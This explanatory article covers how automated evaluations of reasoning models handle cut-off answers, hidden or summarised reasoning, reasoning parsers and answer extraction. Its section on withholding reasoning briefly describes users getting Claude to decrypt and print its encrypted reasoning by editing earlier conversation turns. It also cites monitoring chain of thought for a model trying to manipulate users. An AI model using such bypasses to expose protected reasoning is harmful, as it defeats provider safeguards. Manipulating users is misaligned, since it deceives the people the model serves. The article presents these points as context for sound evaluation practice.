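# How evaluations of reasoning models handle hidden reasoning and cut-off answers

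## How an automated evaluation of a reasoning model works

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in text before it gives an answer. This text is usually called reasoning, but also thinking, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. An automated evaluation sends the model a fixed set of test questions, collects the responses and scores them with a program, usually without anyone reading them. Most benchmarks score only the final answer, which comes after the reasoning. A model can therefore lose marks on a question it was on track to solve because its response ended too early or because the software looked for the answer in the wrong place.

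### Tokens and reasoning

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens $x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1}$, the model outputs a probability $P(x_n \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1})$ for every token that could come next (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text each time.

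The model generates both its reasoning and its answer in this same loop. A marker, usually a closing tag, separates the two, and there is no final answer to score until the model has generated that marker.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes how a model learns to reason at length. The training prompt for a preliminary version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, asked for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and the tags were used correctly, not on the content of the reasoning. As training went on, responses grew longer and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek first limited training responses to 32,768 tokens, and when it doubled the limit, accuracy and response length both jumped. Because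 accuracy rose along with the length of the reasoning, an evaluator who cuts the reasoning short should expect to lose some of the gain.

The number of reasoning tokens a model needs varies greatly by problem, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models.

### The path of one item

A harness is the software that runs an evaluation. Two well-known harnesses are lm-eval, developed by Biderman and colleagues, and *Inspect*, developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An Inspect evaluation starts from a dataset, a table of inputs (the questions) and targets (the correct answers, or instructions for grading). A solver gets a response from the model, in the simplest case by sending the prompt once. A scorer then compares the response with the target, and Inspect records the results in a log.

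For each item, the harness wraps the question in a prompt, often with an instruction about format, such as to put the final answer in a box. It sends the prompt to the model with a few request settings, including temperature, effort and an output limit. The effort setting, a value such as low, medium or high, only guides how much the model reasons. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*, a manual page for Inspect users, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may do no reasoning at all on an easy prompt, even at high effort. The output limit is the largest number of tokens the model may generate for one response, and the software enforces it by stopping generation, even in the middle of a sentence. The model usually has no information about the limit, so it cannot shorten its reasoning to fit.

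Each request to the model returns a set of fields. One holds the text of the response, and another may hold the reasoning or a summary of it, depending on the provider. The stop reason records why generation ended, and a usage count gives the number of tokens, sometimes with the reasoning tokens listed separately. If the reasoning and answer arrive in one block, a reasoning parser splits them at the marker between them. An answer extractor then picks out the string to compare with the target, usually with a search pattern that finds, for example, the last number or the boxed text. In the simplest scoring method, an item gets 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not, and the benchmark score is the average over all items.

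Biderman and colleagues consider this kind of extraction highly imperfect even for ordinary models. Models format their answers differently, so a pattern that works for one model will miss answers from another. A reader who has only the scores cannot tell a wrong answer from a right answer in the wrong format. Reasoning makes extraction harder because the pattern may be applied to a long text full of intermediate results.

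### How a response ends

The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.model*, the reference for Inspect's programming interface, lists six stop reasons. The reason is "stop" if the model finished by itself, "max_tokens" if it reached the output limit, and "model_length" if it ran out of context window, which is the most text it can handle at once, including the prompt. It is "tool_calls" if the model paused to use a tool such as a calculator, "content_filter" if the model refused or a safety filter intervened, and "unknown" for anything else. Some requests fail without producing any response. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, records one request to Gemini Pro that returned neither an answer nor a token count.

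An evaluator can treat cut-off responses differently from finished ones only if the data records why each response stopped. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared twelve models on Indian financial regulations, but its original data release contained no stop reasons or token counts. The release therefore didn't show how many responses the token limit had cut off, and finding that out required running the models again.

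Reasoning and the final answer usually share one output limit. OpenAI's limit covers the reasoning, the visible text and some invisible formatting tokens. OpenAI warns that a response can reach the limit before it contains any visible text, in which case the customer still pays for the reasoning, and suggests setting aside at least 25,000 tokens at first. DeepSeek's documentation for deepseek-reasoner also counts reasoning towards the limit, which is 32K tokens by default and 64K at most. In an earlier version of the page, a setting with the same name limited only the final response after the reasoning, with a default of 4K. Evaluation code that set a limit of 4,000 tokens would therefore have left the reasoning alone under the old rule, but the same code would cut it severely under the new one.

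Long reasoning can use up the whole output allowance unless part of it is reserved for the answer. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, seventeen responses from Alibaba's Qwen models used 32,768 tokens each and ended with no final answer. A response stopped by the output limit is called a cut-off response, and one that contains only reasoning is called a reasoning-only response. Both are far more common under tighter limits. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that Qwen-3 32B was still unfinished at 4,096 tokens on 59.7% of the items in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model.

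### One question, three runs

An invented item shows how this can affect a score: "A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 39 of the pencils. How many are left?" The correct answer is 369. The temperature is zero, so the model generates the same tokens every time. The extractor takes the last number in the text field.

If the token limit is high enough, the full response is 620 tokens long. In its reasoning, the model multiplies 17 by 24 to get 408, then subtracts 39 to get 369 shortly before token 400. It uses about 200 more tokens to check the result with another method, then gives the final answer in one short sentence.

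| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | 2,000 tokens | 400 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Place of the reasoning | its own field | its own field | the text field |
| Stop reason | stop | max_tokens | max_tokens |
| Text field | "369 pencils are left." | empty | unfinished reasoning |
| Extracted string | 369 | none | 369 |
| Score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In run 2 the extractor finds no answer, so the model scores zero even though it had already done the sum. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes this sequence and attributes it to limits that evaluators copy from set-ups for models without reasoning, for which those limits were generous. In *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported a response with an incomplete status, reasoning items but no message in the output, and a token count above zero. *Evaluation of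 Reasoning Models*, NVIDIA's guide to its own evaluation software, warns that benchmarks which do not support an empty answer may produce errors instead of a zero.

Run 3 has the same limit as run 2, and the model generates the same 400 tokens, but the server runs without a reasoning parser and leaves the reasoning in the text field. The extractor picks up 369, the last number before the cut-off, and the item is marked correct by luck, since the model never gave an answer. With a limit of 300, the text might have ended just after 408, and the log would then contain a wrong answer that the model never gave. With a limit of 500, the text would have ended in the middle of the check, with some other number last.

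All three runs use the same model and produce the same first 400 tokens. Their scores differ because of the output limit and the field in which the server put the text.

Raising the token limit often fixes cut-off answers. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), going from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 items and made none worse. A higher limit doesn't fix every response, because providers set ceilings, long responses cost money, and reasoning models are, as NVIDIA notes, more prone than others to fall into loops, which can exceed any limit.

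### What an evaluator has to decide

The problem is recent. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and hid its raw reasoning from users; *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with its reasoning visible. Harnesses had been built around short answers. Many lm-eval tasks have the model generate no text and instead compare the probabilities it gives to the listed options. lm-eval added an option to strip out reasoning only in July 2025, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026).

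Anyone who evaluates reasoning models now has three choices to make. One concerns hidden reasoning, which is reasoning the model generated but the evaluator's records do not contain in full. On the day o1 was released, Willison (2024) objected in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he would be paying for tokens he could not inspect. Without the reasoning, a cut-off response contains almost nothing, so an evaluator cannot tell whether the model was about to answer or making no progress. An evaluator who wants to grade the reasoning itself has at best a summary of it.

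Counting responses with no answer as wrong is defensible if the aim is to measure what a model can do within a given number of tokens. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* scores them that way, but it also reports results for completed responses only, and for the items that all four of its models completed, to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of being cut off. Dropping unfinished responses can also skew the results, because the questions that take longest are probably harder than average, and a model that fails to finish them would not be scored on them.

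The remaining choice is whether to force an answer by stopping the reasoning and making the model, or another model, respond at once. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) appends an answer marker when the reasoning reaches 2,048 tokens and reads the answer from what follows. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), which tests the environmental choices that models make, revised its procedure to let the model finish reasoning and then extract the choice with a separate request. Short limits had left roughly 95% of the responses from two reasoning models without a readable choice. After the revision, the share of responses with a readable choice rose to between 96% and 100% for every affected model.

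Forcing an answer ensures that the log contains one, but the model gives it before finishing its reasoning, and some systems have to be forced more often than others. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* reports that a small Qwen model reached the cap on 41.9% of test questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark after one kind of training and on 35.5% after another. A comparison between the two versions therefore reflects both the quality of their answers and the length of their reasoning.

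## What model providers return in place of the reasoning

Reasoning is often missing from evaluation logs, for one of three reasons. The provider may withhold the text and return a summary or encrypted data. The provider may offer a summary that the evaluator did not request. Or the provider may return the full text and the harness may fail to save it, for instance because it reads the wrong field. The log has the same gap in each case, but the remedies differ. Evaluators can get a missing summary by changing a request setting, and they can change the harness's code so that it saves the text. Outside evaluators cannot recover text that the provider withholds.

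### Closed models

OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning of the models it sells through its API. A response typically contains a reasoning item, which has no readable text by default, followed by a message with the answer. OpenAI adds a summary of the reasoning only if the request asks for one, and customers may first have to verify their organisation to get summaries from the latest models. The request also selects the kind of summary. Some models offer a concise one and others a detailed one, and "auto" gives the most detailed version available. If the customer chooses not to have OpenAI store the response, the reasoning item also carries an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer can send back in a later request but cannot read. The usage data gives the number of reasoning tokens.

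Anthropic's Claude models return "thinking" blocks ahead of the answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, any reasoning text in these blocks is a summary, and no setting returns the raw reasoning. Each block also has a signature, which contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. A setting called "display" controls the readable part: "summarized" returns the summary, and "omitted" leaves the text field empty. The default is "summarized" on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. It is "omitted" on these:

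- Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2
- Claude Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2
- Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5
- Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5
- Claude Haiku 5.5

When thinking is on and the display setting is left at its default, Opus 4.6 returns a summary of its reasoning, while Opus 4.7 returns an empty block. Both requests succeed, so an evaluator could easily miss the change.

An empty thinking block still indicates that Claude reasoned, because if Claude skips the reasoning on an easy question, the response has no thinking block at all. Anthropic also redacts some reasoning for safety and returns a "redacted_thinking" block that holds only encrypted data. Code that saves only "thinking" blocks drops the redacted ones without any warning.

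Google's two interfaces for its Gemini models return at most a summary of the reasoning. The first, generateContent, includes a summary only if the request sets "includeThoughts" to true. The second, the Interactions API, returns a list of steps. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, each thought step has an encrypted signature and sometimes a summary, which is also off by default. Even with summaries turned on, the summary field can be empty because the model reasoned too little to summarise or because the thought was an image. Google reports the number of thought tokens separately, which helps to show whether a summary is missing because the question was trivial or because the request didn't turn summaries on.

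Summaries can also stop arriving with no change on the evaluator's side. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a post on a Google forum, a user reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had suddenly stopped returning summaries for requests that used to produce them. The user said that streaming requests, which deliver the response piece by piece, still returned them. This is one user's report, but a harness that counts empty summaries in every run would catch the problem whatever its cause.

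### Open-weight models and intermediaries

Hosts of open-weight models generally return the full reasoning, because there is little point in hiding it when anyone can download the model and run it. Hosts differ in where they put the reasoning, and a single host may use different fields for different models. Together AI, for example, uses a field called "reasoning" for DeepSeek V4 Pro and for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, and "reasoning_content" for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3. With DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning arrives in the same field as the answer, between a pair of tags.

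The field that contains the reasoning can depend on the host as well as the model. *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?* (2025), a question on Google's developer forum, includes two gpt-oss responses from Google's cloud service, both with the reasoning in "reasoning_content". For the same model, a harness that reads only the "reasoning" field would therefore log the full reasoning text from Together AI and none from Google.

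Some evaluators reach models through an intermediary with its own defaults, such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers through a single interface. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, it requests Claude summaries by default, even for models where Anthropic omits them by default. The same Claude model can therefore return a summary through OpenRouter and an empty block when the evaluator calls Anthropic directly. OpenRouter labels each piece of reasoning as a summary, encrypted data or raw text, but it also supplies the reasoning as a plain string without the label. An evaluator who saves only the string may not be able to tell later whether the model or a summariser wrote it. OpenRouter's "exclude" option lets the model reason as usual but leaves the reasoning out of the response.

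The table shows what an evaluator can log in each case.

| | Readable reasoning | Encrypted copy | Reasoning-token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models | Summary, on request | Yes, if OpenAI does not store the response | Listed separately, also part of the output total |
| Claude | Summary, on request for newer models | Yes, in the signature | Part of the output total |
| Gemini | Summary, on request | Yes, though not in every response | Listed separately, not part of the output total |
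| Open-weight models | Full text | Not needed | Varies by host and model |

### What a summary can show

Anthropic uses a different model to write the summaries and says they preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. Google recommends that developers read Gemini's summaries when a response is unexpected, to see how the model broke down the task. Evaluators can often tell from a summary that the model misread the question or chose an unsuitable method.

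Summaries are much less useful for checking the working line by line. In an example from Anthropic, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary names Euclid's algorithm, gives three lines of division and ends with the result, 21. Raw reasoning like this would show that the model went straight to the answer, but a summary could have left out a different method the model tried first, or a division it got wrong and corrected. Summaries also make it harder to detect responses stuck in a loop, because a summariser is likely to condense the repetition.

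Summaries are easy to mistake for the model's own words because they can be in the first person. Their length is also a poor guide to the difficulty of the question. In an OpenAI example, the summary for a question about the capital of France is nearly eighty words long, much of it about keeping the response brief, and the answer is six words long.

The level of detail in the summaries also varies between Claude models. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, while Mythos Preview's summaries are condensed from the start. Comparing the openings to see which model plans more carefully would therefore partly measure this difference in summarising.

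Several recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching, and these also arrive in thinking blocks. With summaries turned on, an evaluator cannot tell an update from a summary of reasoning. If the output limit stops the response soon after a tool call, the last block may contain a stock notice that this part of the response was interrupted. A program that searches the logs for signs of the model's reasoning should ignore that notice.

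### When only the token count is left

If the log has no summary, the number of reasoning tokens may be the only trace of the reasoning. In the second run of the pencil question, a reader could confirm from a count close to 400 reasoning tokens that the model had used its whole allowance before it began to answer, but could not tell that it had already worked out 369.

Providers count reasoning tokens differently. Google's documentation for the Interactions API includes a sample response with 62 input tokens, 171 output tokens and 297 thought tokens, for a total of 530, so the output figure excludes thought tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Together AI count reasoning as output, and by their method the sample response would have 468 output tokens. An evaluator who compared the "output tokens" of different models without correcting for this would make Gemini appear to use far fewer tokens than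 it does.

All three closed-model companies charge for the full reasoning even when they return only a summary, so a mismatch between the billed tokens and the text in the response is expected. If a log contains only the combined total of reasoning and answer tokens, the evaluator can estimate the length of the reasoning by subtracting the tokens in the visible answer. The summary's tokens are not part of the total, so they should not be subtracted.

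Even a separate count of reasoning tokens may not give the length of a single stretch of reasoning. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more work on each question, and its token figures add up all the work behind the final answer. OpenRouter describes this mode as reasoning in several passes, so a pro response with 30,000 reasoning tokens could come from several shorter passes.

Reasoning-token counts can also be wrong. The forum user who posted the gpt-oss responses had sent the same prompt twice, once at low effort and once at high. The reasoning was a single five-word sentence at low effort and several hundred words at high effort, but the reasoning-token count was zero both times. The totals for generated tokens, 612 and 2,067, look about right for the reasoning and answer together, so the error seems to have been in how the tokens were divided between the two.

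These two requests show that this field can read zero even when a model has reasoned, but they come from one user and do not establish how common the fault was or how long it lasted. The user noticed the error because the response included the reasoning. If a provider that returned no reasoning text made the same mistake, the model would appear to have answered without reasoning, and only an unexpectedly high total or a long wait would suggest otherwise.

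### Prompts that ask for the reasoning

An evaluator who cannot get the reasoning from the API can ask the model to write it out in the answer, but on some newer models this can lead to a refusal. Anthropic says this applies to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5. Such requests used to be standard practice. For example, a sample prompt in Anthropic's older advice told Claude to consider several approaches to a maths problem and "show your complete reasoning".

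The refusal comes from a classifier, a program that screens requests for particular kinds of misuse. Anthropic labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the usual cause is a prompt that asks the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering, keep a running log of its reasoning, or give its reasoning word for word. A "reasoning" field in a structured output format can have the same effect. Evaluators often include such a field, followed by one for the score, when one model grades another's answers, so requests to the grader can be refused as well as requests to the model under test. The wording that triggers a refusal may also be in a system prompt or a tool description, where it is easier to overlook.

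The API reports a refused request as successful, with "refusal" as the stop reason. If the classifier acts before the model has produced any output, the response has no content. The customer still pays for the request. A refused request in a batch is also marked as succeeded, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based on error rates will miss it. A harness that ignores the stop reason may then give the item a zero, as happened with the cut-off pencil question, but here a higher output limit would not help.

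Automatic fallback can hide the refusal. Customers can name other models for Anthropic to try when a request is declined. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that old "show your thinking" instructions can cause more requests to fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluation of Fable 5 would then include answers from Opus 4.8. The response names the model that answered, but nobody will notice the switch unless the harness saves that name. The main token counts cover only the model that answered, and the declined attempt appears in a separate list. With Anthropic's default fallback setting, the refusal stands because the company recommends no substitute model for this category.

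Anthropic advises customers to change the prompt instead of retrying. The new prompt may still have the model briefly justify its answer, cite its evidence or list what it did, but an explanation written as part of the answer may not match the reasoning that came before it. If an evaluator changes the prompt only for Claude, the models are no longer answering the same prompt, and if the evaluator changes it for every model, the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Anthropic reported low volumes of false positives in this category as of September 2026 but gave no rate, so evaluators should count the refusals in their own runs.

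### The case for withholding and the case for access

The main reason providers now give for withholding reasoning is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. Reasoning is especially valuable to the people doing this. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way can gain capabilities it would not otherwise have, without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

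Despite the encryption, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. On its newest models, Anthropic therefore checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged when a customer sends a block back. OpenAI likewise describes its limits on reusing reasoning items as a safeguard against distillation. Anthropic also encrypts reasoning so that a shared or leaked transcript doesn't reveal private information the reasoning can contain.

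In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave a different argument for hiding the raw reasoning. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. It argued that the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered for this to work, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies. It did not want to show users the unfiltered reasoning, and it also cited competitive advantage.

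Evaluators want the raw reasoning mostly for practical reasons. It would show how close a cut-off model had come to an answer, whereas with a summary they would have to trust the summariser. It would also let them recount the tokens, recognise a loop, check the summaries' accuracy and rescore old runs with better software. The encrypted copies don't help with any of this. On Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, they work only for the account that created them or a linked one, so another research team could not even have a model continue from them. Willison's complaint about paying for tokens he could not inspect also still applies, because customers cannot check the token count they are charged for.

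The privacy argument is weak for benchmarks, because their questions contain nobody's personal data. The distillation argument is stronger. It justifies hiding reasoning from anonymous accounts, and providers would find it hard to exempt benchmarks based on the requests alone. To a provider, a benchmark run looks much like distillation, since both involve sending thousands of hard questions automatically and saving every response. A provider that wanted to give evaluators access would therefore have to decide based on who they are. OpenAI already does something like this when it asks organisations to verify themselves before they can see summaries.

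## Separating the reasoning from the answer

Hosts of open-weight models usually return the full reasoning, so either the server or the harness has to separate it from the answer before scoring. Both approaches give the same result for a complete response, but they can differ when the output limit stops the model during its reasoning, as in the pencil question.

### Two ways to separate them

In the first approach, the server splits the model's output at the tags around the reasoning. The evaluator starts the server with a reasoning parser suited to the model. In vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, the setting is `--reasoning-parser`, according to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*. The parser puts the reasoning in one field of the response and the answer in another. The harness scores the answer field without changing it.

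NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing*, a manual page for its Dynamo server software, shows a response to a question about two trains, with the reasoning and the answer in separate fields. The reasoning field contains a short calculation: the first train is 60 miles ahead at 4pm, and the second gains on it at 20 mph, so catching up takes three hours. The answer field contains only the sentence "The second train catches up at 7pm."

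In the second approach, the server has no parser and returns the reasoning and answer together in the answer field. The harness deletes the text up to and including the closing tag and scores the rest. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator harness uses a search pattern that matches any text ending in the closing tag, so the opening tag can be missing.

| | Server splits the text | Harness strips the text |
|---|---|---|
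| Reasoning field | The calculation | Empty |
| Answer field, as returned | "The second train catches up at 7pm." | Opening tag, calculation, closing tag and answer |
| Text scored | "The second train catches up at 7pm." | "The second train catches up at 7pm." |
| Text scored if the limit stops the model after "20 mph" | None | The unfinished calculation, with NeMo Evaluator's default settings |

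### When the closing tag is missing

Harnesses have different rules for a response without a closing tag. The table compares lm-eval, Inspect and NeMo Evaluator with lighteval, a harness from the AI company Hugging Face.

| Harness | What it looks for | Text scored if the closing tag is missing |
|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | A closing tag that the evaluator supplies | Not specified in the release notes |
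| lighteval | A pair of tags | The unfinished reasoning |
| NeMo Evaluator, default | A closing tag | The unfinished reasoning |
| NeMo Evaluator, `include_if_not_finished` off | A closing tag | None |
| Inspect | A reasoning field, a pair of tags or a provider's own format | None if the server has separated the reasoning; otherwise not specified in the manual |

In lm-eval, the evaluator supplies the closing tag through the `think_end_token` option. The release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, list the option for three backends (the programs that run the model): Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang. The notes give no rule for an output without the tag. An evaluator can check how the installed version handles one by running a few questions with a very low output limit and reading the text that reaches the scorer.

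Hugging Face added a feature that strips reasoning from responses to lighteval in August 2025. The code change, Lighteval's *Added post processing (for reasoning tokens) to pipeline* (2025), turned it on by default for most backends but left it off for vLLM. Evaluators who used the default settings on different backends could therefore have scored different parts of the same response. The developer, clefourrier (2025), tested the feature on a small Qwen model and noted that many responses were unchanged because the closing tag never appeared.

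The same developer measured the effect of stripping the reasoning on two benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions on matters such as length and format, stripping raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 32.9% to 58.6% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 35.3% to 68.4%. On AIME 2024, the scores rose by only about one point, well within the margin of error. The effects probably differ because reasoning left in a response counts towards its length and format, while a mathematics scorer extracts a single result, usually from the end. Each run generated new responses, so the comparison isn't exact, but the IFEval gains are more than ten times the standard error of either score.

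NeMo Evaluator lets the evaluator choose whether to score unfinished reasoning through the `include_if_not_finished` option, which is on by default according to NVIDIA's *Reasoning Cleanup*. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_evaluator.adapters.interceptors.reasoning_interceptor* (2025) shows that turning the option off empties every response without a closing tag. This prevents the harness from scoring unfinished reasoning, but it also removes complete answers that the model gave without reasoning. In a sample log from NVIDIA's guide to reasoning models, 812 of 3,672 responses contain no reasoning, and all 812 would have reached the scorer empty with the option off.

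The option can also delete complete answers that the server has already separated from the reasoning. NeMo Evaluator recognises a separate reasoning field only if it is named `reasoning_content`. Some hosts name the field `reasoning` instead, as Together AI does for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The code then searches the answer for a closing tag, finds none and deletes the answer.

Another NeMo Evaluator setting moves reasoning from its own field back into the answer field and puts tags around it. It adds the closing tag even if the model never generated one, so a cut-off response looks as if the model finished reasoning and then produced no answer.

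Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, recognises three reasoning formats and converts each into separate blocks for reasoning and text. A model running on vLLM needs a parser, which the evaluator can name in the Inspect command, unless the model writes the standard tags itself. Inspect's manual describes tagged reasoning as content wrapped in a pair of tags. A response cut off during the reasoning would lack the closing tag and may not be separated correctly, so evaluators who rely on tags should test a cut-off response before a full run.

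In lmms-eval, a harness for models that handle images as well as text, an empty answer left by unfinished reasoning could crash the whole evaluation, even if 99 of 100 items had succeeded. *fix(api/task): handle None generation responses in process_results* (dankit, 2026) traced the crash to a missing value where the harness expected text. The project adopted the fix in May 2026.

### Missing opening tags and mismatched parsers

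Some models never generate an opening tag because the prompt template already contains it. Their output starts with the reasoning, and the closing tag is the only marker. A parser can split a complete response at that tag, but a response cut off during the reasoning contains no tag.

Scored text can contain reasoning even when the server has a reasoning parser. In vllm-mlx, a separate project from vLLM, the *think parser* treats text with only an opening tag as reasoning and text with no tags as the answer. If a model writes its own opening tag and runs out of tokens while reasoning, the answer field is empty. If the opening tag was in the prompt, the output has no tags, so the same unfinished reasoning ends up in the answer field.

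Other parsers avoid this by treating everything as reasoning from the first token until they find a closing tag. But if the model answers without reasoning first, these parsers would label the whole answer as reasoning and leave the answer field empty. NVIDIA marks which of Dynamo's parsers work this way; all the others need an opening tag in the output.

A parser's name is a poor guide to whether it suits a model. In an NVIDIA example, a Qwen model runs with the parser named after DeepSeek-R1 because that parser handles the model's tag format. A parser written for one model can also fail on its successor in the same family.

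A user reported such a failure on vLLM's forum in December 2025, in a post titled *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?* The user had run GLM-4.7 with a parser named for GLM-4.5 and sent the message "Hello, how are you?" The model generated no opening tag. Both reasoning fields in the response were empty, and the answer field contained the entire reasoning, including three draft greetings, followed by the closing tag and the final greeting. The stop reason was "stop", so the response's status didn't indicate a problem.

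In a reply, what appears to be the forum's support bot called this a known issue with the model or its template and suggested changing the template. The fault is clear in the log, but one report is not enough to establish how often it happens.

The damage depends on how the evaluation processes the response next. NeMo Evaluator would remove the reasoning from the GLM response, because its search pattern needs only the closing tag. An extractor that takes the last match would also find the real answer, which comes last, but one that takes the first match would pick up a draft. A scorer that checks length or format would apply its checks to the reasoning as well as the greeting.

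An evaluator can easily detect this fault in complete responses by searching the scored text for leftover closing tags. The search misses cut-off responses because they have no closing tag, so the evaluator has to check the stop reason or read some of the text to find those.

### Extracting the answer

Once the harness has the text it will score, the answer extractor has to find the answer in it. In lm-eval, a filter does this, which EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes as a processing step between the response and the scorer. A filter can also remove spaces or take a majority vote over several responses.

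*Inference for Reasoning Models* isolates the effect of the extraction rule. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, once. Three extractors then processed the same saved responses:

| Extraction rule | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number anywhere in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
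| Number after a phrase such as "answer is", or after an equals sign at the end | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule missed answers the model had written elsewhere. The phrase rule failed mostly because its patterns also matched intermediate steps. The responses were identical, so the difference of almost 36 points comes entirely from the extractors.

Taking the last number worked well here because the responses usually ended with the answer and were fairly short. The output limit was 512 tokens, and in a related run with twice that limit the average response was about 290 tokens. A long reasoning trace contains many more numbers that an extractor could take by mistake, so the last number isn't necessarily the best choice in general.

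Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested extraction on reasoning models. They used three Qwen3 models with 32, 14 and 8 billion parameters and two 8-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, one built on Llama and one on Qwen3. The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options, and the output limit was 4,096 tokens. They compared five rules:

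- **Exact phrase:** text after "answer is" or a similar fixed phrase.
- **Bracketed letter:** an option such as "(C)" near the end.
- **Requested format:** a letter in an answer field that the prompt asks for.
- **Wider phrases:** many variations, such as "C is the correct answer".
- **Last letter:** the last capital A, B, C or D that stands alone.

A response counted as wrong if the rule found no answer in it. The choice of rule changed which model came first. Qwen3-8B came first under the exact-phrase and bracketed-letter rules, and Qwen3-14B came first under the wider-phrase and last-letter rules. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, did not come first under any of these four.

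One Qwen3-32B response shows how the rules can produce different results. The model boxed the text of its chosen option without giving the letter. The exact-phrase rule found nothing, and the wider-phrase rule took an answer from the reasoning. The requested-format rule returned the option's text, which would not match a letter. The last-letter rule returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option.

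The differences on GSM8K were even larger:

| Rule, % correct | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval's strict rule | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| lm-eval's flexible rule | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Requested format | 93.5 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
| Wider phrases | 89.6 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |

With lm-eval's flexible rule, both DeepSeek models appear at least twice as good at school mathematics as Qwen3-32B. When the prompt specifies an answer format and the extractor searches for that format, Qwen3-32B ranks first and the Llama-based model last. The flexible rule's ranking plainly reflects how the models write their answers.

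These figures may overstate the problem for a harness that strips the reasoning first. In the Qwen3-32B example, the wider-phrase rule took its answer from inside the reasoning, so the extractors were searching the whole output. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the extraction rule and leaving the reasoning in. But stripping the reasoning would not have helped with the boxed option text, which was in the final answer.

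Many lm-eval tasks avoid extraction by comparing option probabilities, but this works only if the model would write the option letter next. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that a model recorded as Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% on 1,000 MMLU questions when the harness extracted a letter from its generated text. When the harness instead compared letter probabilities at the start of a chat response, the model scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

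Jo and colleagues propose a method, Answer Regeneration, that puts the letter in that position. It turns the model's reasoning mode off and sends back the question and the model's whole output, followed by "Answer:". The harness then compares the option probabilities or reads the short reply. On MMLU, this beat the best extraction rule for every model, by 1.2 to 5.0 points, and ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size. On GSM8K, it beat every rule for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which scored 91.1% with regeneration and 91.9% with the wider-phrase rule.

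The paper treats the models' ordering by size as a sign that the new scores are more accurate. This is weak evidence, since a larger model can in fact be worse on a particular test. Better evidence comes from 300 MMLU responses on which extraction and regeneration disagreed. People read the reasoning and labelled the answer it supported, and regeneration matched their labels far more often than extraction did.

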